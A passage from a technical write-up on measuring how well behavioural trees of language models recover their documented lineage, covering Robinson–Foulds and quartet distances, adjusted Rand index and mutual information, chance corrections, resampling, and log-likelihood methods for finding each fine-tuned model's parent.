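A defect of 0 doesn't prove that the lineage is correct either. B2 was moved closer to the A models, as might happen to a model trained on A's answers, and the table still fits a tree perfectly. A merged model could be easier to detect. If it keeps some habits found only in A1 and others found only in B1, no single position on a tree can reproduce its resemblance to both parents, and the defect rises above 0.

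For measured distances, the size of the defects is the useful measure. Qiao and colleagues divide the defects by the largest distance in the table and get an average of 0.015 for their 32 models. An outlier such as GPT-2 increases the divisor, which makes defects among the remaining models look smaller.

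## Robinson–Foulds distance: whether the branches match

Robinson–Foulds distance (RF) counts the groupings that appear in only one of two trees. Unlike cophenetic correlation, it does not depend on the heights of the joins.

Cutting an internal branch of a tree divides the models at its leaves into two sets, and this division is a split. Cutting the branch that leads to a single model also divides the leaves, but every tree of the same models has those divisions, so the count ignores them. If one tree has i₁ splits, the other has i₂, and they share e of them, then

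RF = i₁ + i₂ − 2e.

Dividing the distance by i₁ + i₂ normalizes it, so it is 0 when the trees have the same splits and 1 when they share none.

David Robinson and Leslie Foulds published the distance in 1981. *Computing the Distribution of a Tree Metric* (2008) credits Bourque with introducing it and Robinson and Foulds with generalizing it, and calls it by far the most widely used measure of its kind. *On the importance of assessing topological convergence in Bayesian phylogenetic inference* (2024) also describes a weighted version, which adds up differences in branch length. Model cards don't give branch lengths, so only the unweighted count is useful here.

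### The six models, without and with a root

The neighbor-joining tree of the six invented models has three splits:

- A1, A2 | A, B, B1, B2
- A, A1, A2 | B, B1, B2
- B, B1 | A, A1, A2, B2

The reference tree, with one polytomy per family, has only the second of these. RF is therefore 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 out of a possible 4, or 0.5 when normalized.

A score of 0.5 is the best that a tree from either algorithm could have achieved. Both algorithms produce binary trees, in which every branching point has exactly two descendants once the tree has a root, and an unrooted binary tree of six models always has three splits. The reference has only one split, so at least two of the three must be missing from it. The two extra splits here add detail to the lineage without contradicting it, so the score does not mean that half the tree is wrong.

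For rooted trees, the distance compares groups instead of splits. A group is the set of all leaves below a branching point. *The complexity of comparing multiply-labelled trees by extending phylogenetic-tree metrics* (2018) defines the rooted distance as the number of groups found in only one of the two trees. The group of all the models doesn't count because every tree has it. The average-linkage tree has four groups: {A1, A2}, {A, A1, A2}, {A, A1, A2, B2} and {B, B1}. The reference has {A, A1, A2} and {B, B1, B2}. The trees share only {A, A1, A2}, so the distance is 4 + 2 − 2 = 4 out of a possible 6.

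The distance has doubled only because of where average linkage put the root. The branch that leads to B and B1 now produces two groups, one on each side of the root. The larger, {A, A1, A2, B2}, conflicts with the documented B family because it includes B2 without B and B1. If the root were on the branch between the families, the distance would be 2, which is again the lowest possible.

The unrooted score can't detect the misplacement of B2, because with only two families, an unrooted tree doesn't show on which side of B2 the families separate. A third, unrelated family would reveal the error if its models joined the tree between B2 and the pair of B and B1. No single cut would then separate the B family from everything else, so that documented split would be missing even without a root. Collections with several families can therefore use the unrooted distance, which doesn't depend on a guess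 about the root.

### Correcting for polytomies

The penalty for refinement grows with the size of the families. An unrooted binary tree of n models has n − 3 splits, so if the reference has r splits, at least n − 3 − r of the tree's splits will go unmatched. For example, if 30 models fall into six families of five and the lineage gives no further detail, the reference has six splits and the behavioral tree has 27. The distance is then at least 21 out of a possible 33, so even a tree that gets every family right has a normalized distance of 0.64.

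Pompei, Loreto and Tria (2011) had this problem with trees of human languages and proposed a corrected score in *On the accuracy of language trees*. The score is the fraction of splits in the inferred tree that contradict the reference. An inferred split is compatible with a documented split if one of its two sides lies entirely within one side of the documented split. It contradicts the reference if it is incompatible with at least one documented split.

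All three splits of the neighbor-joining tree pass, so the corrected score is 0 out of 3. For example, the pair {A1, A2} lies within {A, A1, A2}. The same idea applies to rooted groups, where two groups are compatible if one contains the other or they share no members. Of the four groups in the average-linkage tree, only {A, A1, A2, B2} fails, because it overlaps the B family without containing it, so the score is 1 out of 4.

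The corrected score ignores documented splits that the behavioral tree lacks. This doesn't affect whether a binary tree is penalized for contradicting the documented lineage, because a binary tree lacks a documented split only when one of its own splits contradicts that split. But a tree with polytomies of its own could have fewer errors because it leaves some of the branching order unresolved.

### How one misplaced model can produce the maximum distance

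Suppose ten models form a chain, each fine-tuned from the one before. With every model at a leaf, the reference tree pairs models 9 and 10, then adds model 8, then model 7, and so on back to model 1. The tree has eight groups, all of which contain model 10.

Now suppose the last round of training changed model 10 so much that the behavioral tree puts it outside all the others, next to the root, but keeps the other nine in the right order. None of the eight groups in this tree contains model 10, so the two trees have no group in common and RF is 16, the maximum for ten leaves. Böcker, Canzar and Klau (2013) give a similar example in *The generalized Robinson-Foulds metric* and point out that removing the single leaf makes the trees identical.

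Because of this, the distance reaches its maximum long before two trees have nothing in common, and it can't distinguish a tree with one bad placement from a random one. It is also coarse, because the distance between two unrooted binary trees always changes in steps of 2. For six models, it can only be 0, 2, 4 or 6.

Another weakness is that the distance counts all unmatched splits equally. A tree that swaps two fine-tunes deep within a family may lose one split. A tree that puts one model from a 20-member family in another family may also lose one, the split around the whole family, even though the other 19 models are still together. If the lineage doesn't record the family's internal order, a tree that scattered all 20 models would lose only that same split.

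One remedy is to count the fewest times a branch must be cut off and reattached elsewhere to turn one tree into the other. In the chain example, the count is one. According to *Tree rearrangement graphs admit paths of decreasing Robinson-Foulds distance* (2025), researchers generally prefer such distances but have no practical way to compute them for large trees, whereas the time needed to compute RF grows only in proportion to the number of leaves.

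### Giving partial credit for similar groups

Generalized Robinson–Foulds scores give credit for groups that are similar but not identical. Böcker and colleagues match groups in one tree with groups in the other and charge a cost for each match. In the simplest version of their main proposal, matching the groups Y and Z costs

2 − 2 · |Y ∩ Z| / |Y ∪ Z|,

where the fraction is the number of models in both groups divided by the number in either. Identical groups cost 0. A group without a partner costs 1, as in ordinary RF. The score is the lowest total cost of any permitted matching. For the 20-member family with one model missing, the fraction is 19/20 and the match costs 0.1. Ordinary RF would charge 2, one for the documented group and one for its near copy.

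In the chain example, each documented group of three to nine models has a near copy in the behavioral tree that lacks only model 10. A group of s models shares s − 1 of them with its copy, so the match adds 2/s to the distance. The seven matches add 2 · (1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/9) = 2.66. One group in each tree is unmatched, which adds 2. The total is 4.66, compared with 16 for ordinary RF.

A matching must respect the structure of the trees. If one group contains another, their partners must be nested in the same way, and groups with no members in common must have partners with no members in common. Without this rule, the best-scoring matching could pair groups from unrelated parts of the trees. But Böcker and colleagues prove that computing the score under this rule is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for all large trees.

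Partial credit doesn't remove the penalty for refinement. In the average-linkage tree of the six models, {A, A1, A2} has an exact match, and matching {B, B1} to {B, B1, B2} adds 2/3 to the score. The other two groups have no match and add 1 each, for a total of 2.67. With the root between the families, the score would be 2, all from the groups {A1, A2} and {B, B1}, which the lineage has no information about.

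### Quartet distance

Quartet distance compares the two trees four models at a time. An unrooted tree can split four models into two pairs in three ways, the same three that the four-point condition compares. The distance is the share of all sets of four models that the two trees pair differently.

The chain example has 210 sets of four models. Both trees pair the models the same way in the 126 sets that don't include model 10. In the other 84, the reference tree pairs model 10 with the latest of the other three models, while the behavioral tree pairs it with the earliest. The distance is therefore 84/210 = 0.40. Two random binary trees disagree on two thirds of the sets on average, because only one of the three possible pairings matches, so a distance of 0.40 still shows that the chain is mostly correct.

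Quartet distance also needs a correction for polytomies. The six models form 15 sets of four. The lineage determines the pairing only for the nine sets with two A models and two B models, and the neighbor-joining tree agrees on all nine. Each of the other six sets has three models from one family, and a polytomy leaves the pairing open. Ordinary quartet distance counts these six as disagreements and gives 6/15 = 0.40. Pompei and colleagues count only the sets for which both trees have a pairing and the pairings differ, then divide by the number of sets whose pairing the reference determines, which gives 0/9.

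For rooted trees, the equivalent uses sets of three models and asks which two are closest. The lineage determines 18 of the 20 sets. The average-linkage tree has 6 of them wrong, all with B2, one other B model and one A model. This is how the scores compare for the six models:

| | Unrooted tree | Average-linkage root | Root between the families |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF | 2 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
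| Splits or groups that contradict the lineage | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Documented sets of four (unrooted) or three (rooted) wrong | 0 of 9 | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

Quartet distance is also biased. Pompei and colleagues explain that when two branches trade places, RF depends on how far apart they were in the tree, while quartet distance depends on how many leaves they carry. A tree with many small mistakes inside families can therefore have a low quartet distance. In Pompei and colleagues' trees of the Indo-European languages, for example, 31% to 35% of the splits contradicted the expert classification, but only 7% to 8% of the sets of four languages did.

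### Trees of languages

Linguists infer a tree from measured differences and check it against an expert classification, much as researchers do for model lineage. The expert classification leaves many branchings unresolved. Pompei and colleagues used the *Ethnologue*, a catalogue of the world's languages, as their reference. Their data were lists of up to 100 common words for languages in about 50 families. To measure the distance between two languages, they counted the letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn each word in one language into its counterpart in the other, adjusted for word length, and averaged over the list. They built trees with neighbor joining and two newer algorithms, and scored ten random trees per family for comparison.

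| Average over all language families | Inferred trees | Random trees |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected RF | 0.23–0.25 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary quartet distance | 0.44–0.46 | 0.77 |
| Corrected quartet distance | 0.08–0.10 | 0.41 |

Under the ordinary quartet distance, the inferred trees seem only moderately better than random ones. Correcting for polytomies reduces the inferred trees' distance by about four fifths and the random trees' distance by slightly less than half. Most of the apparent error came from missing detail in the *Ethnologue*. The ordinary distance also correlated at almost −0.7 with how detailed a family's classification was. With the correction, the correlation was between 0.11 and 0.14.

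The corrected averages still include five families whose classification has no usable branching, so every tree scores 0 on them, even a random one. Without these five, the average corrected RF would be 0.25 to 0.28 for the inferred trees and 0.93 for random ones. A family of models whose lineage is a single polytomy would lower an average in the same way without testing the inferred tree.

Pompei and colleagues also report ordinary RF, but they seem to divide the values for inferred and random trees by different numbers. The classification of the 11 Kadugli languages has no internal branches, so the normalized formula should give 1 for any binary tree. The random trees score 1, but the inferred trees score 0.36, which is their eight splits divided by 22, twice the number of languages. A normalized RF is hard to interpret unless its author states the divisor.

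The reference tree may be partly based on the tree being tested. Greenhill, Drummond and Gray (2010), in *How Accurate and Robust Are the Phylogenetic Estimates of Austronesian Language Relationships?*, scored 4,200 candidate trees of 400 languages, built from basic vocabulary. The median quartet distance to the *Ethnologue* was 0.223. They then made a second reference from the best-supported of their own trees by moving the 25 languages that linguists would place elsewhere, and the distance fell to 0.085. The 0.085 is much weaker evidence because the second reference matches their tree wherever they left it unchanged.

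Greenhill and colleagues found that random trees had a median distance of 0.685 from their own best-supported tree. This is not quite the right baseline for 0.223, which was measured from the *Ethnologue*, because a reference with polytomies can give random trees a different score. Greenhill and colleagues attribute at least 21 of the 25 misplacements to borrowing, in which a language takes words from a neighbor. Borrowing moves a language in the tree without changing its ancestry, much as distillation can move a model.

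A study of translations comes closer to a behavioral tree, because it recovers ancestry from finished text. In *Found in Translation*, Rabinovich, Ordan and Wintner (2017) grouped English translations of European Parliament speeches by source language. The translations kept traces of the original grammar, such as how often certain sequences of parts of speech appeared. The researchers used these traces to build a tree of 17 languages, with English represented by untranslated texts, and then did the same with translations into French.

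They decided against Robinson–Foulds because moving a single leaf can produce the maximum distance. Instead, they counted the branches on the path between each pair of leaves and summed the squared differences between the two trees. With distances scaled from 0 to 1, the best set of features scored 0.353 for English and 0.367 for French, compared with an average of 0.724 for random trees. Connecting words such as "but" and "however", which translators tend to add regardless of the source language, scored 0.626 and 0.678, not much better than chance. This is a useful control because a feature that carries little information about ancestry should produce a poor tree.

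Polytomies also cause problems for leaf-pair distances. In the six-model reference, two models from the same family are always two branches apart, and two from different families are three apart. In the neighbor-joining tree, A1 and B are five apart because the extra splits lengthen the path. The squared differences over all 15 pairs add up to 24, although the tree doesn't contradict the lineage. Rabinovich and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a binary reference tree, but documented model lineages are rarely binary.

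### How often chance would produce a match

The number of possible trees gives the simplest baseline. Three leaves have one unrooted tree. A binary tree with n leaves has 2n − 3 branches, and a new leaf can attach to any of them, so there are 3 trees for four leaves and 3 · 5 = 15 for five. In general there are

(2n − 5)!! = 1 · 3 · 5 · … · (2n − 5)

unrooted binary trees of n leaves. A root can go on any of the 2n − 3 branches, so the number of rooted trees is (2n − 3)!!, or 105 for five leaves. For ten leaves the numbers are already 2,027,025 and 34,459,425.

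An exact match between small trees is therefore weak evidence. Yax and colleagues recovered the unrooted branching of five Mistral descendants, but a random tree would have had a 1 in 15 chance of matching it. If they had also found the correct root, the chance would have been 1 in 105.

When the reference has polytomies, many different trees agree with it, so a match is easier. Of the 105 unrooted binary trees of the six models, 9 contain the split between the families. These 9 have an RF of 2 and the other 96 have an RF of 4, so a random tree averages 3.83. A random tree would score 2 about 9% of the time, even though 2 is much better than the average.

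This calculation assumes all 105 trees are equally likely, which clustering algorithms don't guarantee. An alternative is to shuffle the model names on the leaves of the behavioral tree, much as in the Mantel test. For the six models, this gives the same p-value, 1 in 10. Shuffling compares the real tree only with trees of the same shape, and it also works for larger trees and for any of the corrected scores.

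## Adjusted Rand index: whether the groups match

Often only a model's family is documented, so the reference has no branches within families to compare. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well groups taken from the behavioral tree match the family labels.

Cutting a tree at a chosen height splits it into groups by undoing every join above the cut. In the average-linkage tree of the six invented models, the last two joins are at heights 6 and 9.25. A cut between them undoes only the last join and leaves two groups, {A, A1, A2, B2} and {B, B1}. The obvious choice for the number of groups, k, is 2 because there are two documented families.

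A contingency table counts how many models each family has in each group:

| | {A, A1, A2, B2} | {B, B1} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B family | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The index is computed from pairs of models. Two models in the same cell of the table are grouped together by both the lineage and the tree, and a cell with m models contains m(m − 1)/2 such pairs. The cells here contain 3, 0, 0 and 1 pairs, so both groupings put T = 4 pairs together. The lineage puts P = 6 pairs together, the tree puts Q = 7 together, and there are N = 15 pairs in all.

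The original Rand index of 1971 is the share of all pairs on which the two groupings agree. Here they agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, 4 that both put together and 6 that both separate, which gives 0.67. In a large collection the index is nearly always high, because most pairs belong to different families and almost any grouping separates most of them. With the family sizes of Bruckner's 165 models, a tree cut into 165 single-model groups would score about 0.91. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (Fränti, 2026) reviews the common measures and advises against only the original Rand index.

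Hubert and Arabie (1985), in *Comparing partitions*, corrected the index for chance. In the notation of Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, the result is

ARI = (T − PQ/N) / (½(P + Q) − PQ/N).

The term PQ/N is the average number of agreeing pairs when family labels are assigned at random. Here it is 6 · 7 / 15 = 2.8. Of the ten possible divisions into two families of three, four give 4 agreeing pairs and six give 2, which also averages to 2.8. The term ½(P + Q) = 6.5 is the maximum, which only identical groupings reach. The index is therefore (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. Random labels score 0 on average, and a grouping scores below 0 if it agrees with the lineage less than expected by chance.

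### Why nearest-neighbor accuracy can be much higher

On the same distances, nearest-neighbor accuracy is 5 out of 6. Both scores reflect the same mistake about B2. Nearest-neighbor accuracy counts it as one error among six models. The ARI counts pairs, and all five pairs that include B2 are wrong because the tree separates B2 from B and B1 and groups it with the three A models.

Warrens and van der Hoef show how to break the ARI down by family. A family scores 1 if all its members stay together and 0 if they stay together only as often as chance predicts. The A family scores 1. The B family scores −0.25, because the tree keeps one of its three pairs together and chance would keep 1.4. These scores are more useful than the overall ARI of 0.32 because they show which families the tree splits.

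Nearest-neighbor accuracy also needs a chance level. If the labels were random, a model's neighbor would match with probability (n − 1)/(M − 1), where n is the size of the model's family and M is the number of models. For the six models, that is 2/5, or 40%. Bruckner gives a chance rate of 18.4% for 163 models, leaving out the two that have no relative in the collection and so could never match. This equals 30/163, the share of Qwen models, so it appears to be the success rate of always guessing the largest family. Shuffled labels would match about 9% of the time, so the published baseline is stricter.

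The measure can also overstate how well the tree recovers families. If a family of 20 is split into ten pairs scattered across the tree, every member still has a relative as its closest neighbor, so accuracy is 100%. Near-duplicates, such as two dated versions of one model, will usually be each other's closest neighbors, so including many of them raises accuracy without testing the tree much.

### How a cut can hide the families

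Suppose 20 models belong to four families of five. Most are at a distance of 2 from their relatives and 5 from everyone else. But three of the families each have one model that has changed so much that it is 9 from its relatives, 10 from the ordinary models of other families and 12 from the other two outliers. Every model's closest neighbor is a relative, so nearest-neighbor accuracy is 100%.

Average linkage joins the ordinary members of each family at height 2 and joins the four families to each other at height 5. The outliers come last, at about 9.8, 9.9 and 10. Cutting the tree into four groups, the documented number, therefore gives one group of 17 and three single models. Of the 40 same-family pairs, 28 are together in the large group, but this group has 136 pairs in total, so chance alone would give 40 · 136 / 190 = 28.6. The ARI is

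(28 − 28.6) / (88 − 28.6) = −0.01.

With groups of these sizes, no assignment of the 20 models to four families of five could score above 0.04. The low score comes from the cut and is almost no evidence of whether relatives are near each other. A cut between heights 2 and 5 gives an ARI of 0.79, with seven groups made up of the four families (three of them missing a member) and each of the three outliers on its own.

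### Choosing where to cut

Stanford NLP Group's *Hierarchical agglomerative clustering* lists several criteria for choosing a cut. A common one is to cut at the largest gap between successive joins, which doesn't require the labels. In the 20-model example, the largest gap is between 5 and 9.8, so this rule also gives the cut that scores −0.01.

It is tempting to try every cut and keep the best. For the six models, the scores are:

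| Number of groups | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | 0 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0 |

The score is highest at k = 3, where B2 is a group of its own. Reporting only this score would leave out that the tree's next join puts B2 with the wrong family. Choosing the best cut after seeing the labels also removes the chance correction. Over all ten ways of dividing the six models into two families, the best cut scores 0.21 on average, not 0.

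Scores without a chance correction are also biased toward groupings with many groups. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) describes a test that generated random groupings of 100 objects into 2 to 10 groups and selected whichever was closest to a reference with four groups. Although the groupings were unrelated to the reference, the uncorrected scores clearly favored those with ten groups. The ARI reduced this bias considerably.

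The cleanest solution is to fix k or the cut height before looking at the labels. One can also choose the height on some of the families and compute the score on the others. This works fairly well for behavioral distances if the prompts stay the same, because a height of 0.3 then means the same thing for both sets of models.

One can also report the score at every k, as in the table above. Edward Fowlkes and Colin Mallows proposed this in 1983 for comparing two trees, using a different index. *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017) defines a measure for both hierarchies and flat groupings.

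A simpler score also avoids the cut. It is the probability that a random same-family pair joins lower in the tree than a random pair from different families, counting a tie as half. Random labels give 0.5 on average. The six-model tree scores 0.78 and the 20-model tree 0.74, so the second tree is clearly better than chance despite its ARI of −0.01. The score doesn't determine which groups to use, so an application that needs groups still needs a cut.

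### Unequal families and catch-all labels

The number of pairs grows with the square of a family's size, so large families dominate the ARI. Qwen accounts for 18% of Bruckner's models but about 36% of the same-family pairs.

As an extreme case, suppose 30 models consist of one family of 20 and five families of two, and the tree keeps the large family together but splits each small one into single models. It gets five of the six families wrong, yet it keeps 190 of the 195 same-family pairs together and has an ARI of 0.98. Fränti prefers to count the groups that have no counterpart in the other grouping. If each family is matched to the group with which it shares the most models, five of the tree's 11 groups are left unmatched, which is easier to interpret than an ARI of 0.98.

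A catch-all label can also distort the ARI, which treats the 17 models that Bruckner labels "other" as one family and counts all 136 pairs among them as relatives. A tree that correctly separated these models would lose points, but the loss is modest. If the tree got every other family exactly right and left each of the 17 by itself, the ARI would still be just under 0.94. This label alone therefore can't explain a score near zero, such as the 0.023 that Bruckner measured.

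It matters more for nearest-neighbor accuracy, where those 17 models are about a tenth of the total and most have no real relative to find. A catch-all label can also raise a score. Unusual models may end up in one leftover group simply because they don't fit anywhere else, and that group then counts as a match with the label. Giving each unrelated model its own label solves both problems for the ARI. For nearest-neighbor accuracy, one has to exclude these models as test cases but can keep them as possible wrong neighbors.

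### Adjusted mutual information

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) is the main alternative to the ARI. Instead of counting pairs, it measures how much knowing a model's group reduces the uncertainty about its family. If a family and a group have a and b models, share m of them, and there are M models in all, the mutual information is

I = Σ (m/M) ln(M · m / (a · b)),

where the sum runs over all cells of the contingency table that aren't empty. The uncertainty in a single grouping is its entropy, H = −Σ (a/M) ln(a/M). AMI then applies the same kind of correction as the ARI:

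AMI = (I − expected I) / (½(H of the families + H of the groups) − expected I).

For the six models at k = 2, the mutual information I is 0.318, its expected value is 0.127 and the average entropy is 0.665, so the AMI is 0.36. At k = 3, the AMI is 0.73. The ARI for the same cuts is 0.32 and 0.71, so the choice of index hardly matters here.

It matters more in the collection with one large family and five small ones, where the AMI is 0.87 and the ARI is 0.98. AMI penalizes the errors in the small families more, but 0.87 is still high for a tree that recovered only one family out of six.

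Romano and colleagues show that the ARI and AMI are special cases of one formula that differ in a single parameter. They recommend the ARI when the documented families are large and about equal in size, and AMI when sizes are uneven and some families are small, because AMI gives more weight to groups that contain only one family. They compare two groupings of 150 objects in three families of 50. The first recovers one family perfectly and gets 44 of 50 right in each of the others. The second gets 48, 46 and 46 right. The second grouping scores higher on the ARI, 0.81 to 0.79, and the first scores higher on AMI, 0.77 to 0.74.

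Model collections usually have families of uneven size, so AMI is often the better choice. But it doesn't correct for a bad cut. When the 20 models are cut into one group of 17 and three single models, AMI is also −0.01.

### What counts as chance

Both indices usually assume that a random grouping has the same group sizes as the real one. Gates and Ahn argue in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) that this is the wrong comparison for a tree cut into k groups, because the researcher fixes the number of groups but not their sizes. They would keep the documented families fixed and compare them with every possible grouping into k groups, each equally likely.

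This changes the ARI only from 0.32 to 0.33 for the six models, but from −0.01 to −0.78 for the 20 models. Most ways to divide 20 models into four groups are far more even than 17, 1, 1 and 1, and they put fewer unrelated models together. So the cut is about as good as a random division with the same group sizes, but much worse than a typical random division into four groups.

Gates and Ahn tested the effect on 35 studies of gene activity in cancer, using average linkage. In seven of them, the result was better than chance under the usual assumption but worse than chance under theirs, and some of these seven had an ordinary ARI above 0.4. In three others, the result changed from worse than chance to better.

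Their alternative isn't obviously right for behavioral trees either, because average linkage doesn't produce all groupings equally often and tends to leave outliers in groups of their own. Under the usual assumption, the index shows whether the labels fit these particular groups better than shuffled labels would. Under the alternative, it also penalizes the tree for producing groups of unsuitable sizes. A report should state which test it uses.

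A third assumption, the multinomial model, treats the language models as a random sample from a larger population. *Adjusting the adjusted Rand Index* (2020) shows that under this assumption the usual correction is biased when the two groupings are related, which is the case of interest here. The bias shrinks as the number of language models grows relative to the number of cells in the contingency table. Here there are 165 language models and 361 cells (19 families by 19 groups), so the bias may not be negligible. Hubert and Arabie warned, in a passage quoted in *Comparing Two Partitions of Non-Equal Sets of Units* (2018), that different corrections can give noticeably different values.

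*Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) objects more generally that any such correction depends on an assumed way of randomizing and makes the score harder to interpret. Unlike 5 out of 6, an ARI of 0.32 can't be read as a proportion. This is a good reason to publish the contingency table along with the index.

### Testing the labels and resampling the prompts

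A permutation test shows how far a score can differ from its expected value of 0 by chance. It keeps the tree's groups fixed and shuffles the family labels, much as the Mantel test shuffles model names.

For the six models at k = 2, four of the ten possible divisions score 0.32, so the p-value is 0.4. The ARI is positive, but it is no real evidence that the groups follow the lineage. Nearest-neighbor accuracy gives stronger evidence from the same distances. If tied neighbors share the credit equally, the documented division has the highest accuracy of the ten, for a p-value of 0.1.

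If a researcher chose the best cut after seeing the labels, the test must repeat that choice in every shuffle. The documented division's best score of 0.71 is again the highest of the ten, so the p-value is 0.1.

Many small families allow a much stronger test than two larger ones. In a pilot study, Bruckner used 14 models in seven pairs, each a large and a small model from the same family, and found that distances were smaller within families than between them (permutation p = 0.0008). Fourteen models can be divided into pairs in 135,135 ways, so a p-value this small was possible even with so few models.

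Bruckner's main study instead uses a binomial test for nearest-neighbor accuracy, which treats each model as an independent trial. Models that are each other's closest neighbor succeed or fail together, so the test overstates the evidence. The reported p-value is below 10⁻³⁰, so this is unlikely to change the conclusion, but it could matter in a smaller study.

Romano and colleagues give an upper limit on the p-value that requires no shuffling. If a score is z standard deviations above its expected value, its p-value is at most 1/(1 + z²). For the six models, z is 1.22, and the limit of 0.4 happens to equal the exact p-value. The limit is usually far too cautious, since z must be about 4.4 before the limit falls below 0.05.

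A permutation test takes the distances as given, so it can't show whether other prompts would have produced the same tree. A bootstrap can address this by resampling the prompts. From a set of 40, it draws 40 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then recomputes the distances, builds and cuts a new tree, and scores it. Repeating this a thousand times gives a range of scores.

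The range can be misleading for small collections because the index moves in jumps. In the six-model tree, B2 is only slightly closer to the A models than to B and B1. If a new draw of prompts reverses that order, B2 joins its own family and the ARI rises from 0.32 to 1. If this happened in 30% of draws, a 95% interval would run from 0.32 to 1, although almost no draw would score in between. Reporting how often B2 joins each family is more informative.

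The resampling has to keep related prompts together. In Bruckner's data, for example, a model's favorite color in English may well predict its favorite color in Russian. Drawing whole tasks, each with all four languages, keeps these prompts together, but with only ten tasks the resulting range will be rough.

Bruckner did resample the prompts, but to study how reliably the method verifies a model's identity, not to estimate a range for the ARI. The error rate varied between 9% and 18% across random sets of four prompts, and between 7% and 10% across sets of 32. The second range is narrow partly because any two sets of 32 drawn from the same 40 prompts share at least 24, so it understates how much the result could change with entirely new prompts.

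The bootstrap over prompts leaves the models and their labels unchanged, so it can't show how the method would do on other families. Drawing models with replacement inflates accuracy, because a model drawn twice has its own copy as its closest neighbor, at distance 0. Leaving out one family at a time avoids this and also shows whether the score depends on a single large family.

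## Trees made on purpose, where every parent is known

Researchers who fine-tune the models themselves know every parent, so the reference tree contains no errors. Ogawa and colleagues built 25 such trees of language models.

The simplest configuration starts from the base model Llama-3.2-3B. The base has two children, one fine-tuned on math word problems and the other on summarization. Each child has two children of its own, one fine-tuned further to describe data in words and the other to translate German into English. This gives seven models in total.

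Four other configurations each change one thing. One uses a larger Llama base with 8 billion parameters, and one uses Qwen2.5-3B. Another adds a third round of fine-tuning, for a total of nine models. The last trains all six fine-tunes on summarization, using four datasets. Ogawa and colleagues built every configuration five times with different random seeds. They trained every fine-tune as a LoRA adapter with the same settings.

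### Scoring parents and generations

The adjusted Rand index is not useful here because all the models in a tree belong to one family. Robinson–Foulds distance requires placing every parent at a leaf, which removes the direction of descent. *Witness Overlap* (2026) separates the task into two stages, finding a family and then finding the direction of descent within it, and these trees test the second stage.

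Ogawa and colleagues use two scores, both excluding the root. Parent-match accuracy is the share of models that the estimated tree attaches to the correct parent. Guessing at random among the six other models would be right one time in six. Depth-match accuracy is the share of models that the tree places the correct number of fine-tuning steps from the base.

Suppose an estimated tree reverses the math model and its translation child, so that one branch runs from the base to the translation model, the math model, and then the data-to-text model. Five of the six links are correct if direction is ignored. But two models have the wrong parent, so parent-match accuracy is 4/6, and three are at the wrong depth, so depth-match accuracy is 3/6. If the tree instead swapped the two translation models between branches, parent-match accuracy would again be 4/6 but depth-match accuracy would be 6/6,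 so a high depth score doesn't mean that the branches are right.

### Why similarity has no direction

For comparison, Ogawa and colleagues also built trees from output disagreement, which is how often two models differ in their most likely next token. They adapted this measure from Model Provenance Testing, a method for checking a claimed parent. They then took the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the models with the smallest total distance. Unlike average linkage and neighbor joining, this method can place a model between others, so a parent can link directly to its children.

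Output disagreement is symmetric, so the distance from a parent to its child equals the distance from the child to the parent, and the table cannot show which came first. If the base, the math model and the translation model form a line, the links are consistent with a history that starts at any of the three, just as a tree of seven models has seven possible starting points.

In the main experiment, every method receives the true root. All links must lead away from the root, so knowing it fixes the direction of every link. The output-disagreement tree therefore needs no other information to direct its links, and the experiment mostly tests whether each method puts the links in the right places.

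### From log-likelihoods to a directed tree

Ogawa and colleagues propose two methods, TRACE-Edge and TRACE-Set, that use a measure whose value changes when the two models being compared are swapped. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the answers it was trained on, and any model later fine-tuned from it starts with that increase.

The first step is to give a model a question x with its reference answer y and record the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. The average log-likelihood is

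S(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

where |y| is the number of tokens. The model doesn't generate anything, so there is no randomness from sampling. But a service that returns only text can't provide these numbers.

For each task t, δₜ(f → m) is the value for a model m minus the value for a possible parent f, averaged over 100 examples. It measures how much better m fits the task than f does. Swapping f and m reverses the sign.

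If f is the true parent, m should have gained on one task and stayed about the same on the others. If f is a grandparent, m should have gained on two. If f is a descendant of m, m should look worse on at least one task, and if the two are on different branches, there should be both gains and losses. TRACE-Edge combines these expectations in one score:

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δₘᵢₙ|),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the two largest values across tasks and δₘᵢₙ is the smallest.

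Take four models: a base, its math and summarization fine-tunes, and a translation model fine-tuned from the math model. Suppose the training raises the log-likelihood by 0.6 on math, 0.5 on summarization and 0.4 on translation, and has no side effects. The scores are then:

| Possible parent | Math | Summarization | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Math | – | −0.1 | 0.4 |
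| Summarization | 0.1 | – | 0.1 |
| Translation | −0.4 | −0.1 | – |

Compared with the base, the translation model has gained 0.6 on one task and 0.4 on another, which gives a score of 0.2. Compared with the math model, it has gained 0.4 on one task and lost nothing, so the math model is the better candidate for its parent. The reverse direction, with the translation model as the parent of the math model, scores −0.4. The formula never gives both directions of a pair a positive score.

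The last step finds the maximum spanning directed tree, which is the tree with the highest total score in which every model except the root has one parent. Here it picks the highest number in each column, for a total of 1.5. Picking each model's best parent separately doesn't always work, because three or more models could form a loop. The Chu–Liu/Edmonds algorithm finds the highest-scoring tree even in those cases.

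The score can pick the wrong parent even without noise. If math training had raised the log-likelihood by 1.0, the base would score 0.6 as the translation model's parent, higher than the math model's 0.4. With two rounds of training and no side effects, the grandparent scores higher than the true parent whenever the first gain is more than twice the second.

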